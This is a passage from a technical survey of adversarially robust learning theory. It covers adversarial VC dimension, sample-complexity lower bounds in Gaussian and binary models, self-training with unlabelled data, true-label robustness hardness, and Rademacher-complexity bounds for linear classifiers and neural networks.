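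Their method accounts for the adversary in the predictor instead of the loss. For each h, they define a corrupted hypothesis h̃. If h gives the same label everywhere in U(x), then h̃(x) is that label. Otherwise, h̃(x) is ⊥, an output that counts as wrong whatever the true label is. For the threshold at 5 with r = 1, h̃ outputs 0 below 4, ⊥ from 4 up to 6, and 1 from 6 onwards. The ordinary loss of h̃ always equals the adversarial loss of h.

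This does not quite turn the problem into ordinary learning. A learner that returned some other function with values 0, 1 and ⊥, such as a vote over several corrupted hypotheses, might not have any actual predictor to go with it. But the equality is enough for uniform convergence. Cullina and colleagues define the adversarial VC dimension as the largest number of labelled examples on which the corrupted hypotheses can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. It is the VC dimension of the adversarial loss class under another name. If its value is v, RERM learns from a sample of order

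( v log(v/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

and they note that a more refined argument, called chaining, improves this.

### Halfspaces keep their dimension

Cullina and colleagues proved that halfspaces in D dimensions have adversarial VC dimension D + 1, the same as without an adversary, under any attack that limits the ℓp norm of the perturbation, with p ≥ 1. The count above gives no bound here because each U(x) is infinite.

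Their proof uses distances to the boundary. A halfspace predicts 1 where a·x > b and 0 where a·x < b. Rescale a and b so that a move of length 1, measured in the attack's norm, changes a·x by at most 1 and some move achieves this. For example i, let c_i be +1 if the label is 1 and −1 if it is 0. Then

s_i = c_i (a·x_i − b)

is the distance from x_i to the boundary, with a minus sign if x_i is on the wrong side. The halfspace withstands the attack on example i exactly when s_i > r.

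The distances (s_1, …, s_n) depend linearly on the D + 1 numbers in a and b, so they all lie in a subspace of dimension at most D + 1. If n ≥ D + 2, there is a nonzero vector w perpendicular to that subspace. Reverse its sign if necessary, so that its entries add up to at least 0. Now suppose that some halfspace withstands the attack on exactly those examples where w_i > 0. Then s_i − r is positive where w_i is positive and at most 0 elsewhere, so

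Σ w_i (s_i − r) > 0

But Σ w_i s_i = 0, because w is perpendicular to the distances, so the same sum equals −r Σ w_i, which is at most 0. No halfspace can produce this pattern, and neither can a constant predictor, which behaves on a finite sample like a halfspace whose boundary is very far away. Therefore no set of D + 2 examples can be shattered. Some sets of D + 1 examples can be shattered. One consists of the origin and the D unit vectors, which ordinary halfspaces shatter, spread out until r is negligible.

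The result does not depend on the radius r, so RERM over halfspaces has the same agnostic guarantee as ordinary ERM, up to constants. A larger r can raise the lowest adversarial risk a halfspace can attain, but it does not increase the number of examples RERM needs to get within ε of that minimum.

### When the dimension falls or rises

An adversary with unlimited control over some directions lowers the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces. Suppose inputs have 100 coordinates and the adversary can set 40 of them to anything. A halfspace that gives any weight to those 40 coordinates has adversarial loss 1 on every example, since the adversary can move any input across the boundary. The useful halfspaces depend only on the other 60 coordinates, so the adversarial VC dimension is 61 instead of 101. In general, Cullina and colleagues subtract the dimension of the largest subspace along which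 the adversary can move without limit from the standard VC dimension.

To show that the dimension can also rise, they use points in D-dimensional space with whole-number coordinates. For each point v, the class contains a predictor h_v that outputs 1 at v and 0 everywhere else. No predictor outputs 1 at two points, so the VC dimension is 1. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to 1. They then take D examples, all labelled 0, where example i has −1 in coordinate i and 1 in all the others.

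The predictor h_v errs on example i if the adversary can move that example to v. When every coordinate of v is 0 or 1, the adversary can do this exactly when v_i = 0, because moving from −1 to 1 would take a change of 2. In two dimensions, the four choices of v give all four loss patterns:

| v | Loss on (−1, 1) | Loss on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
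| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

In D dimensions the 2^D choices give all 2^D patterns, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least D. Each input has k = 3^D altered versions, so D is about 0.63 log₂ k. A class with d = 1 can therefore have an adversarial loss class whose dimension grows in proportion to log k, so the general bound on that dimension must include the logarithm.

Cullina and colleagues conclude that an adversary can slow down learning as well as raise the lowest achievable risk. This is correct for RERM. If D = 1,000 and P is uniform over the 1,000 examples, a training sample of 500 misses about 61% of them on average. RERM may then return the v that has 1 in the coordinates of the sampled examples and 0 in the rest. This v has a training adversarial risk of 0 but a population adversarial risk of about 61%.

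The same problem is trivial for a learner that picks v at random from a large enough block of points, without seeing any data. Every h_v has adversarial loss 1 on every example labelled 1, because the adversary can always move the input to a point other than v. The learner therefore only needs to avoid a v within reach of many examples labelled 0, and a random choice will almost certainly do this for any P. A high adversarial VC dimension thus suggests that uniform convergence may fail, but it does not prove that the class is hard to learn.

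### Infinite perturbation sets

These bounds show that robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) works for every class of finite VC dimension when k, the number of allowed perturbations per input, is finite, and for halfspaces under norm-bounded attacks even when k is infinite.

On a computer, k is always finite, but it can still be too large to give a useful bound. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If the adversary can change each by up to 8, there are up to 17^3,072 altered images, and log₂ k is about 12,600. For halfspaces, d log₂ k is then more than 38 million, whereas the geometric argument gives 3,073. Even for a class with d = 4, d log₂ k is about 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

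If inputs are real numbers, a ball of any positive radius contains infinitely many points, so d log k is infinite. Replacing the ball with a fine grid does not solve the problem, because a predictor from a class with finite VC dimension can still change its label between grid points. Cullina and colleagues left the adversarial VC dimension of neural networks for future work. A better proof cannot extend the bound to every class with finite d, because Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that the adversarial loss class can have infinite VC dimension even when d is finite. For finite k, new proofs in 2026 showed that the best possible learner does not need the factor of log k, which had been an open question.

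## Distributions on which robust learning needs more data (2018–2023)

The VC-dimension bounds give sample sizes that are enough for every distribution, but a particular problem might need far fewer examples. Showing that an adversary makes learning harder requires a problem that is easy without the adversary and a proof that every learner needs more data with it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave such a proof for a mixture of two Gaussian distributions in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They wanted to explain why an adversarially trained network had classified only 47% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack. The network classified 87% correctly without the attack, so ordinary overfitting could not account for most of the failure.

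### The two-Gaussian model

The labels in this model are +1 and −1, with equal probability. An input with label y is

x = yθ + σg

where θ is a fixed vector of length √D that the learner does not know, and g is standard Gaussian noise, independent in each of the D coordinates. A typical entry of θ has size 1. The noise level σ can be as high as a small constant times D^(1/4), so in high dimensions the noise swamps the signal in any single coordinate. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to r.

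One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner computes w = yx, which is θ plus noise, and labels a new input x′ by the sign of w·x′. The prediction is correct when the score y′(w·x′) is positive, where y′ is the true label. This score is the dot product of two noisy copies of θ, so it averages θ·θ = D. In high dimensions, almost all its variation comes from the dot product of the two noise terms, which has a standard deviation of about σ²√D. With σ = D^(1/4)/2, this is D/4. The average score is then four standard deviations above zero, so the error is about 0.003%.

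The adversary lowers the score most by shifting each coordinate of x′ by r in the harmful direction, which removes r(|w₁| + … + |w_D|). After one example, w is nearly all noise and its entries average about 0.8σ in absolute value, so the adversary removes about 0.8rσD from a score of D. Averaging yx over n examples cuts the noise in each entry of w to σ/√n. The learner therefore needs more than roughly 0.64r²σ² examples, which is of order r²√D. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times r²√D examples bring the adversarial risk below 1% for r up to 1/4, and that one example is enough when r is at most D^(−1/4)/4.

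The table shows this calculation for D = 100 million, σ = 50 and r = 1/4, with every entry of θ equal to +1 or −1. In each coordinate, the adversary's shift is only 1/200 of the noise level σ.

| Examples averaged | Average score | Most the adversary can remove | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 998 million | 0.003% | about 100% |
| 100 | 100 million | 102 million | about 0 | 75% |
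| 200 | 100 million | 73 million | about 0 | about 0 |

A learner that knew θ could use w = θ, and the adversary could then remove only 25 million, so a robust classifier exists but is hard to find from the data.

### The lower bound for every learner

Averaging might simply be a poor rule. Schmidt and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound that covers every learning rule and every kind of classifier, with unlimited computing power. They draw the entries of θ from a standard normal distribution and set σ to a constant times D^(1/4). If n is at most a constant times

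r²√D / log D

then any learner's expected adversarial risk is at least (1 − 1/D)/2. A constant predictor has an adversarial risk of 1/2, so a learner with this little data has gained almost nothing over ignoring the input.

The proof depends on how much the sample reveals about θ. By Bayes' rule, θ given the sample is Gaussian around a vector z, which is the average of yx multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Given the sample, a new input labelled +1 is therefore Gaussian around z, and one labelled −1 is Gaussian around −z with the same spread. If no entry of z is larger than r in absolute value, the adversary can subtract z from every input labelled +1 and add it to every input labelled −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so every classifier is wrong half the time.

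z is small enough when its largest entry is below r. Each of its D entries has a standard deviation of √(n/(n + σ²)), or about √n/σ, and the largest is about √(2 ln D) times that. The largest entry therefore stays below r as long as n is below about r²σ²/(2 ln D). With the table's values of D, σ and r, every learner given four examples has an expected adversarial risk of at least 48%.

This lower bound applies to a family of distributions, one for each θ. Every learner has some θ that is hard for it, but no single θ is hard for all learners, because a learner designed for that θ would need no data. The upper bound for averaging holds for every θ of length √D. The √D rate is consistent with the 2026 proofs that robust learning has the ordinary worst-case rate, because halfspaces already need about D examples on their worst distributions without an adversary.

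For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072 and √D/ln D is about 7. Multiplying by r² = 1/16 brings this below 1, before any constants, so the bound alone cannot account for the 40-point difference between 87% and 47%. In the published version, Schmidt and colleagues say the bound might not apply to real data because the noise may be smaller than in the model, or because the learner may have prior information about θ, some of which is already built into the architecture of image networks. They also note that the adversary in the proof applies the same shift to a whole class, regardless of the classifier. The bound therefore also covers a change in θ itself between training and testing.

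### Binary inputs and thresholding

A second model behaves almost identically to the first unless there is an adversary, in which case the two differ considerably. Here θ has entries +1 and −1, and each coordinate of x equals the matching entry of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ and its negative otherwise. When τ is at least a suitable constant times D^(−1/4), one example is again enough for an ordinary risk of at most 1%.

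Linear classifiers again need more data to be robust. Each coordinate carries an average signal of only 2τ, so small shifts can cancel it. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a linear classifier needs at least on the order of r²D/log D examples, which is again √D/log D for r close to τ. They also prove that no linear classifier has a small adversarial risk once r exceeds 3τ. The sample bound, too, averages over θ, so it concerns a family of distributions.

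A simple non-linear step removes the need for extra data. Before classifying, the learner replaces every coordinate that is at least 0 with +1 and every other coordinate with −1. If r is below 1, an adversary cannot move a coordinate past zero, so this step restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has an adversarial risk of at most 1% for every θ. Whether robust learning needs the extra √D therefore depends on the distribution and, for binary inputs, on the kind of predictor, not only on high dimension.

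Schmidt and colleagues tested whether thresholding helps on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. When they replaced the first layer of a small network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network reached good robust accuracy with significantly fewer examples. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many values.

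They also trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more examples than reaching it on unmodified images. On SVHN, the only set large enough for both accuracies to level off, ordinary accuracy did so with far fewer examples. The robust accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because for each sample size they report the best test result over several training radii and network sizes, and they measure robustness with a 20-step attack. The experiments cover only particular networks under adversarial training, so unlike the Gaussian theorem, they do not rule out another learner that needs fewer examples.

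### Supplying the missing examples without labels

In the Gaussian model the learner is short of information about θ, and inputs carry most of that information even without labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that unlabelled inputs can fill the gap. They set σ² = √(n₀D), so that n₀ labelled examples give an expected ordinary risk of at most 1/3. With labels alone, averaging brings the expected adversarial risk down to 0.1% after

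4r²√(n₀D) examples

and the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues rules out useful robustness below r²√(n₀D)/(8 log D).

Their method is self-training. The learner averages yx over the n₀ labelled examples and uses the resulting classifier to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs. It then averages again, over the unlabelled inputs and their guessed labels. An expected adversarial risk of 0.1% now takes n₀ labelled examples and

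288r²√(n₀D) unlabelled inputs

provided r²√(D/n₀) exceeds some constant. This is 72 times as many inputs as the supervised guarantee requires, but the number of labels no longer grows with D.

Wrongly guessed labels do little harm because they mostly shrink the average without changing its direction. If a third of the guessed labels are wrong, the signal falls to a third of its size but still points along θ, while the noise keeps shrinking as inputs accumulate. The guarantee holds for every θ in the Gaussian family, but it depends on the unlabelled inputs being relevant. If only a fraction α of them come from the model and the rest are noise, the number of relevant inputs needed grows by a factor of 1/α. When half are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many inputs in total.

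Two other groups independently reached similar conclusions that year. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the adversarial risk into accuracy and stability parts. A predictor fails on an example either because it mislabels the original input or because its prediction changes somewhere in U(x), and checking for a change requires no label. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that, in a simple model, the sample size needed with unlabelled data matches that of supervised learning up to constants. On CIFAR-10, its method achieved over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled examples.

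For their own CIFAR-10 experiment, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came. They used a classifier to select the images most like the ten CIFAR-10 classes and excluded near-copies of test images. They then used an ordinary network to predict the labels, and trained a second network for robustness on these images and the original CIFAR-10 training images. With r = 8/255 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the 2019 results were as follows.

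| Training method | Accuracy under the best attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, a form of adversarial training, on 50,000 labelled images | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| Robust self-training with 500,000 more images | 62.5% | 89.7% |
| Ordinary self-training with the same images | 0% | 96.4% |

These were record figures for robustness at the time, and later methods have surpassed them. The SVHN experiment gives a cleaner comparison of the value of inputs and labels, because the true labels of the extra images were available. At r = 4/255, training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% accuracy under attack. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and restoring the labels added a further 0.4 points.

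Carmon and colleagues asked whether enough unlabelled data always closes the gap between ordinary and robust learning, and later work in PAC theory took up the question. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still use the Gaussian model in *Robust Alignment* to argue that order √D unlabelled points close the gap. In practice, though, such methods usually make the extra points by altering the training images, which supplies less new information than fresh draws.

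### Scoring against the true label of the altered input

All the results so far score predictions against the label of the original input. The exact-in-the-ball alternative scores them against the true label of the altered input, which a target function c supplies:

true-label risk of h = probability that h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x)

Suppose inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and the adversary can flip one bit. The target is the conjunction "bit 1 and bit 2", which outputs 1 when both bits are 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. The target has lower adversarial risk than a predictor that always outputs 0 under one of the two definitions, and higher risk under the other.

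| Predictor | Adversarial risk, by the original label | True-label risk |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 3/4 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The adversary can change the target's output on the quarter of inputs that have both bits equal to 1 and on the half that have exactly one. Each change counts as an error if the output is compared with the original input's label. If it is compared with the true label of the changed input, the target is never wrong, but the constant 0 predictor is wrong wherever the adversary can reach an input with both bits equal to 1. Gourdeau proves that, under the uniform distribution, the constant 0 has lower adversarial risk than the target for conjunctions of this type of any length when errors are judged by the original label.

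The true-label definition never penalises a correct predictor, but the learner does not know the true labels around its examples, and this can make robust learning impossible. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, consider a distribution on which bits 1 and 2 are always equal. The target is either "bit 1" or "bit 2", and the learner cannot determine which from a sample of any size. Either guess has zero ordinary risk, since the two agree on every input that occurs. But if the adversary flips bit 1, they disagree, and any predictor is wrong on the flipped input for one of the two targets. Its true-label risk is therefore at least 1/2 for at least one of them.

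Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to every class on D-bit inputs, except trivial ones with at most two functions that differ on every input. For any other class, no learner can withstand a single flipped bit on all distributions using a number of examples polynomial in D. The result rules out a distribution-free guarantee, and proving it takes only one bad distribution per class. Gourdeau concedes that the example with duplicated bits may be unfair, since an input whose duplicated bits differ might be meaningless. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable on all distributions if perturbed inputs are instead judged by the original input's label.

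### Exponential cost from concentration of measure

Could a sensible distribution, known to the learner in advance, restore the guarantee? Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, show that it may not, because of a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. Even a very small set of inputs lies fairly close to almost all the others. For uniformly random strings of D bits, McDiarmid's inequality implies that if a set has probability p, then all but a fraction q of strings are within

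√(D/2) · ( √ln(1/p) + √ln(1/q) )

flips of it. Gaussian inputs and points on a sphere behave similarly.

The proof starts with two possible targets that disagree on a set of probability about 1/(100n). With 99% probability, none of the n training examples falls in that set, and the learner cannot tell the targets apart. For at least one of them, its predictor is then likely to be wrong on half the set or more. This error region is tiny, but by concentration an adversary who can flip a constant times √(D log n) bits can push almost any input into it. To withstand r flips, the learner must make the region so small that the adversary cannot reach it from most inputs, and this takes

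n ≥ 2^(constant · r²/D)

For D = 10,000 and a million training examples, the error region has a probability of about 5 in a billion. Flipping about 460 of the 10,000 bits is enough to reach it from 99% of inputs.

If r is a fixed small fraction of D, the required sample size is exponential in D. Even when r is only √D·(log D)², it exceeds every polynomial in D. These bounds apply to halfspaces, conjunctions and other classes that contain pairs of functions at every small distance from each other. They show that some target in the class is hard to learn under a single fixed distribution, even if the learner knows the distribution. For halfspaces through the origin under a Gaussian distribution, Diochnos and colleagues extend this result to at least half of all targets.

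Halfspaces avoid this problem under the original-label definition, where their adversarial VC dimension is only D + 1, because an agnostic learner only has to match the best predictor in the class. With such a strong adversary, concentration also places almost every input near the boundary of any predictor that assigns each label to a substantial share of inputs, so no such predictor has low adversarial risk. Under the true-label definition, the target always has risk 0, and the learner has to come close to that.

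### Conjunctions and the logarithmic limit

Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that no polynomial number of examples is enough to robustly learn conjunctions under the uniform distribution if the adversary can flip r of the D input bits and r grows faster than log D. Gourdeau later sharpened this to a lower bound of 2^(κr) examples, for any κ below 2 and large enough r.

The proof uses two conjunctions of 2r bits each that share no bits. With r = 10, each conjunction requires 20 particular bits to be 1, which happens for about one random input in a million. A sample of 100,000 inputs therefore has an 83% chance of being labelled all 0 whichever conjunction is the target. But 59% of inputs have at least ten of the second conjunction's 20 bits equal to 1, and the adversary can flip the rest. The second conjunction then outputs 1, while the first almost always still outputs 0. Any predictor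 must disagree with one of them on the altered input, so its true-label risk is at least 29% for one of the two targets. A predictor that always outputs 0 would have an ordinary risk of about one in a million.

The result holds for one distribution and, again, for some hard target in the class. It carries over to any class that contains this one, including decision lists (chains of if-then rules) and halfspaces.

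When r is at most a constant times log D, 2^(κr) is at most polynomial in D. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that a sample of polynomial size is then enough if the distribution is log-Lipschitz, meaning that flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a fixed factor. The uniform distribution is log-Lipschitz, and so are some distributions whose bits depend on each other. The condition rules out the duplicated bits of the earlier example, because flipping one of them would reduce the input's probability to zero.

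The learner is the textbook one for conjunctions. It begins with all D bits in its conjunction and removes a bit whenever that bit is 0 in an example labelled 1. It succeeds for one of two reasons, depending on the length l of the target:

- If l is at most of order log D, examples labelled 1 are common enough for the learner to find the target exactly. Under the uniform distribution, 2^(l+1) ln(D/δ) examples suffice, or about 20,300 for l = 10, D = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.
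- If l is larger, the learner may keep too many bits and output 0 where the target outputs 1. This rarely matters, because a random input has so many of the target's bits equal to 0 that r flips can seldom make them all 1.

Gourdeau extends the logarithmic limit to decision lists with conditions of any fixed size. Some classes, such as parity functions, have no such limit. A parity function outputs whether a chosen set of bits has an odd sum. Under log-Lipschitz distributions, a learner can identify the target parity function exactly from random examples, and an exact copy has a true-label risk of 0 however many bits the adversary flips.

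### Asking about nearby inputs

The learner has difficulty because it does not know the labels near its examples, so letting it ask about them might help. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies two kinds of question.

With a local membership query, the learner picks a point near a training example and receives its true label. Such queries do not raise the logarithmic limit for conjunctions. Under the uniform distribution, the number of examples and queries together must still be exponential in r. If the learner could query any point, it could identify the conjunction exactly with D queries. It would start from the string of all 1s, which the target labels 1, and change one bit at a time to 0 to see which bits affect the label. That string is about D/2 flips away from a typical training example, so local queries don't reach it.

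In a local equivalence query, the learner submits a predictor and asks whether it agrees with the target everywhere within distance λ of a training example. If it doesn't, the answer includes a point where the two disagree. When λ is smaller than r, distribution-free learning remains impossible for a wide range of classes, however large the sample. When λ equals r, each query reveals the true-label loss on one example. The learner can then correct its predictor until the training risk is 0, and uniform convergence applies as it does for robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM). The guarantee holds for all distributions and needs a sample size linear in the VC dimension of the true-label loss class. Gourdeau bounds that dimension by order D³ for halfspaces over real-valued inputs.

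Gourdeau and colleagues bound the number of queries separately, using the number of mistakes that an online learner, which sees one example at a time, could make before it settles on the target. For halfspaces over the real numbers, there is no such bound, because the points where the learner's hypothesis and the target disagree can lie ever closer to the true boundary. Gourdeau and colleagues obtain a finite bound in this case only by limiting the precision of the adversary's changes.

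## Bounds for linear classifiers and neural networks from weight norms (2018–2024)

VC bounds do not depend on the size of a predictor's weights. The VC dimension of a neural network grows at least as fast as the number of weights, and image networks usually have more weights than training examples, so VC bounds on their generalisation gap exceed 1. Halfspaces have the same VC dimension with and without an adversary, so their VC bound is no larger under attack. In 2018, Yin and colleagues and, independently, Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh used Rademacher complexity to derive bounds that depend on the size of the weights instead of their number.

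### Margins in the Rademacher bound

The labels are again +1 and −1. A linear classifier computes the score w·x and returns its sign, so its prediction is correct when the margin y(w·x) is positive. The worst-case margin is the lowest margin the adversary can cause by choosing a point in U(x).

The bound uses a loss that changes gradually with the margin. For a chosen γ > 0, the ramp loss is 1 when the margin is at most 0, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at γ. It is never below the ordinary loss, and its slope is at most 1/γ. By a standard contraction inequality, the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses is therefore at most 1/γ times that of the margins. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the class satisfies

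R(w) ≤ (share of training examples with worst-case margin below γ) + (2/γ) Rad + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Rad is now the complexity of the worst-case margins. Many papers call this quantity, or the corresponding one for losses, the adversarial Rademacher complexity. A larger γ shrinks the second term but usually increases the first, because more training examples fall short of the required margin.

### The linear case

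As in the two-Gaussian model, an ℓ∞ attack of radius r can lower the margin by r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case margin is therefore

y(w·x) − r‖w‖₁

Suppose the class contains all weight vectors with ‖w‖_p ≤ W. The norm ‖w‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |w_j|^p, so p = 2 gives the Euclidean length. To compute Rad, draw random signs σ₁, …, σ_n and write u for the sum of σ_i y_i x_i and S for the sum of the signs. The best w in the class maximises

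w·u − rS‖w‖₁

Without the second term, this is the ordinary problem. The second term adds at most r|S|‖w‖₁, and ‖w‖₁ is at most D^(1−1/p) times ‖w‖_p, with equality when all weights have the same size. The average of |S| is at most √n. Dividing by n gives

adversarial Rad ≤ ordinary Rad + rW·D^(1−1/p)/√n

The extra term is unavoidable up to a constant. S is negative about half the time. When it is, the class contains a weight vector whose entries have equal size and the same signs as those of u, and this vector makes the expression at least r|S|W·D^(1−1/p). Since |S| averages about 0.8√n, the adversarial complexity is at least about 0.4 times the extra term. Yin and colleagues also proved that the adversarial complexity is never below the ordinary complexity.

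The table gives the extra term for W = 1, r = 0.1 and n = 1,000. If every input has length 10, the ordinary complexity for p = 2 is at most 0.316.

| Coordinates D | Extra term for p = 1 | Extra term for p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | 0.003 | 0.044 |
| 784 | 0.003 | 0.089 |
| 3,136 | 0.003 | 0.177 |

Only p = 1 removes the dependence on D, but W = 1 allows different classifiers in the two columns. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 can have ‖w‖₁ as large as √D, when all its weights have equal size. In the two-Gaussian model, the best classifier has such weights if every entry of θ is +1 or −1. The p = 1 class then needs W = √D to contain it, which makes the extra term r√D/√n, the same as for p = 2. An ℓ1 limit therefore helps when a few coordinates are enough to classify the inputs.

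For p = 2, the factor √D comes from measuring the attack and the weights in different norms. Changing every coordinate by r moves the input a Euclidean distance of r√D. If the adversary could move the input a Euclidean distance of only r, the margin would fall by r‖w‖₂ and the extra term would be rW/√n for any D.

### Experiments with ℓ1 regularisation

Yin and colleagues tested the linear theory on MNIST. In each run they drew 1,000 training images and minimised the training adversarial loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. Because the classifiers were linear, they could compute the worst perturbation exactly, so the results do not depend on the strength of an attack algorithm. Over ten runs per setting, the adversarial generalisation gap shrank as λ increased. A four-layer network trained on all of MNIST showed the same trend under projected gradient descent. However, a stronger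 penalty can also raise the training adversarial risk, so a smaller gap need not mean a lower population risk.

A second test compared the original 784-pixel images with versions of 196 and 3,136 pixels. In the larger version, four pixels of value a/2 replaced each pixel of value a, which kept the image's Euclidean length the same. The linear classifiers' gap grew with the number of pixels, as the theory suggests. But the radius r stayed fixed, so relative to the pixel values, the attack was twice as strong on the larger images as on the originals. The gap may have grown as much for this reason as because of the number of pixels.

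*Concave Certificates* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a convolutional network trained on 1,000 MNIST images. The network's gap was larger with 196 coordinates than with 3,136, and making the network deeper or wider did not make the gap grow sharply. The linear result therefore doesn't directly apply to networks.

### Why ordinary covers do not fit networks

A feedforward network with L layers computes

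f(x) = A_L ρ( A_(L−1) ρ( … ρ(A₁x) … ) )

where the A_j are matrices of weights and ρ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let m, the width, be the largest number of values in any layer, including the input.

The usual way to bound the Rademacher complexity of such a class is to cover it. A cover of precision ε is a finite list of networks such that, for every network in the class, some network on the list has losses on the training sample that differ from its losses by at most ε in root mean square. Dudley's integral combines the logarithms of the list's length at all precisions into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

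In 2017, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky built such a list one layer at a time for ordinary loss. The first layer always receives the same n training inputs, so the list needs only enough matrices to approximate every output the layer can produce from them. The approximate outputs are then the fixed inputs to the second layer, and so on.

An adversary chooses the altered inputs after seeing the weights, so a small change in the weights can move the worst input a long way. For example, suppose a classifier on the line has score wx, and the adversary can move the input x = 1, with label +1, by up to r = 0.5. The worst altered input is 0.5 for w = 0.01 but 1.5 for w = −0.01. In a deep network, the worst input depends on all the layers, including those that the layer-by-layer argument has not yet reached. A list that is accurate on the original inputs may therefore be inaccurate on the altered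 ones.

Another standard method, layer peeling, fails for the same reason. It bounds the complexity of the full network in terms of the complexity of the network without its last layer, but the worst input for one is generally not the worst input for the other.

### Surrogate losses and a budget for the whole distribution

The early papers replaced the adversarial loss with a larger loss that involves no search over inputs. Khim and Loh's tree transform lets the adversary choose the worst case separately at each layer. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) say in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* that the resulting overestimate grows exponentially with depth.

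For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite program, which can be solved efficiently, to bound how much the adversary can change the scores. If the absolute values of the first-layer weights sum to at most b₁ and the second layer has a suitable norm of at most b₂, the attack adds 2rb₁b₂/(γ√n) to their bound. Like the corresponding term in the linear case with p = 1, this term does not depend explicitly on D.

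A surrogate loss that is never below the adversarial loss gives a valid upper bound on the population adversarial risk. However, the bound's training term is the average surrogate loss, which can be close to 1 even if the training adversarial risk is 0, so the bound does not limit the adversarial generalisation gap. A 2021 bound by Gao and Wang covers only one attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that increases the loss.

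Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, also change the loss, but they start from a different adversary. Instead of limiting the change to each input, they limit the average squared distance over the whole distribution to r². This is a limit on the Wasserstein distance between P and the altered distribution Q. The adversary may leave most inputs alone and move a few a long way. For any price c > 0,

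expected loss under Q ≤ cr² + E[ largest value over z of (loss at z − c‖z − x‖²) ]

On the right-hand side, the adversary incurs a penalty of c times the squared distance it moves an input. It can choose the moves that turn P into Q, for which the average penalty is at most cr². If the loss is smooth in the input and c is large enough, the expression in brackets has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. The expectation is then close to its training average, with an error of order 1/√n that depends on the size of a cover of the class.

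An adversary who moves each input by at most r also stays within this budget, so the guarantee covers ordinary ℓ2 attacks on the same smooth loss. Its training term is again not the training adversarial risk. Because the penalty c is large, the guarantee is most useful for small perturbations.

### Bounds on the actual adversarial loss

In 2020, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri analysed the worst perturbation directly for networks with one hidden layer. If the inputs have length at most B, an ℓ2 attack has radius r, and the two layers have norms at most M₁ and M₂, their general bound is of order

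(B + r) M₁M₂ √(mD log n) / √n

where m is the number of hidden units. With D = 3,072 and m = 512, √(mD) is about 1,250. They removed the dependence on width in a second bound, but only under additional assumptions about the network.

Deep networks have no simple formula for the worst perturbation. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated before 2023, avoids the need for one. Suppose h₁ has a higher adversarial loss than h₂ on some example, and reaches that loss at an altered input x₁. The adversarial loss of h₂ is at least its ordinary loss at x₁, so the two adversarial losses differ by no more than the ordinary losses of h₁ and h₂ at x₁. A list of networks therefore covers the adversarial losses if, for every network in the class, some network on the list has nearly the same ordinary loss at every input the adversary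 can reach.

Their list achieves this by approximating the weights themselves. If two networks have nearly the same weights, they have nearly the same output on every input of limited size. The price is that the list has to approximate each weight separately, so its length is exponential in the number of weights. Let N be that number, and let the Frobenius norm of layer j, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, be at most M_j. For an ℓ2 attack and a loss with slope at most 1, the complexity is at most

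24 (B + r) M₁M₂…M_L √( N log(3L) / n )

With a million weights, ten layers and 50,000 examples, this is about 200 even if B + r and the product of the norms are both 1. For two layers, the bound improves on that of Awasthi and colleagues by a factor of √(log n).

Mustafa and colleagues instead cover the perturbation set with a grid and build an enlarged sample that pairs every training example with every grid point. If the loss changes slowly enough between grid points, an ordinary cover on the enlarged sample also covers the adversarial losses. The enlarged sample can be enormous, but its size enters the bound only through the square root of its logarithm. With ten values per coordinate, the grid for a CIFAR-10 image has 10^3,072 points, and the square root of the logarithm is 84. For D-dimensional inputs, this term grows at least as fast as √D.

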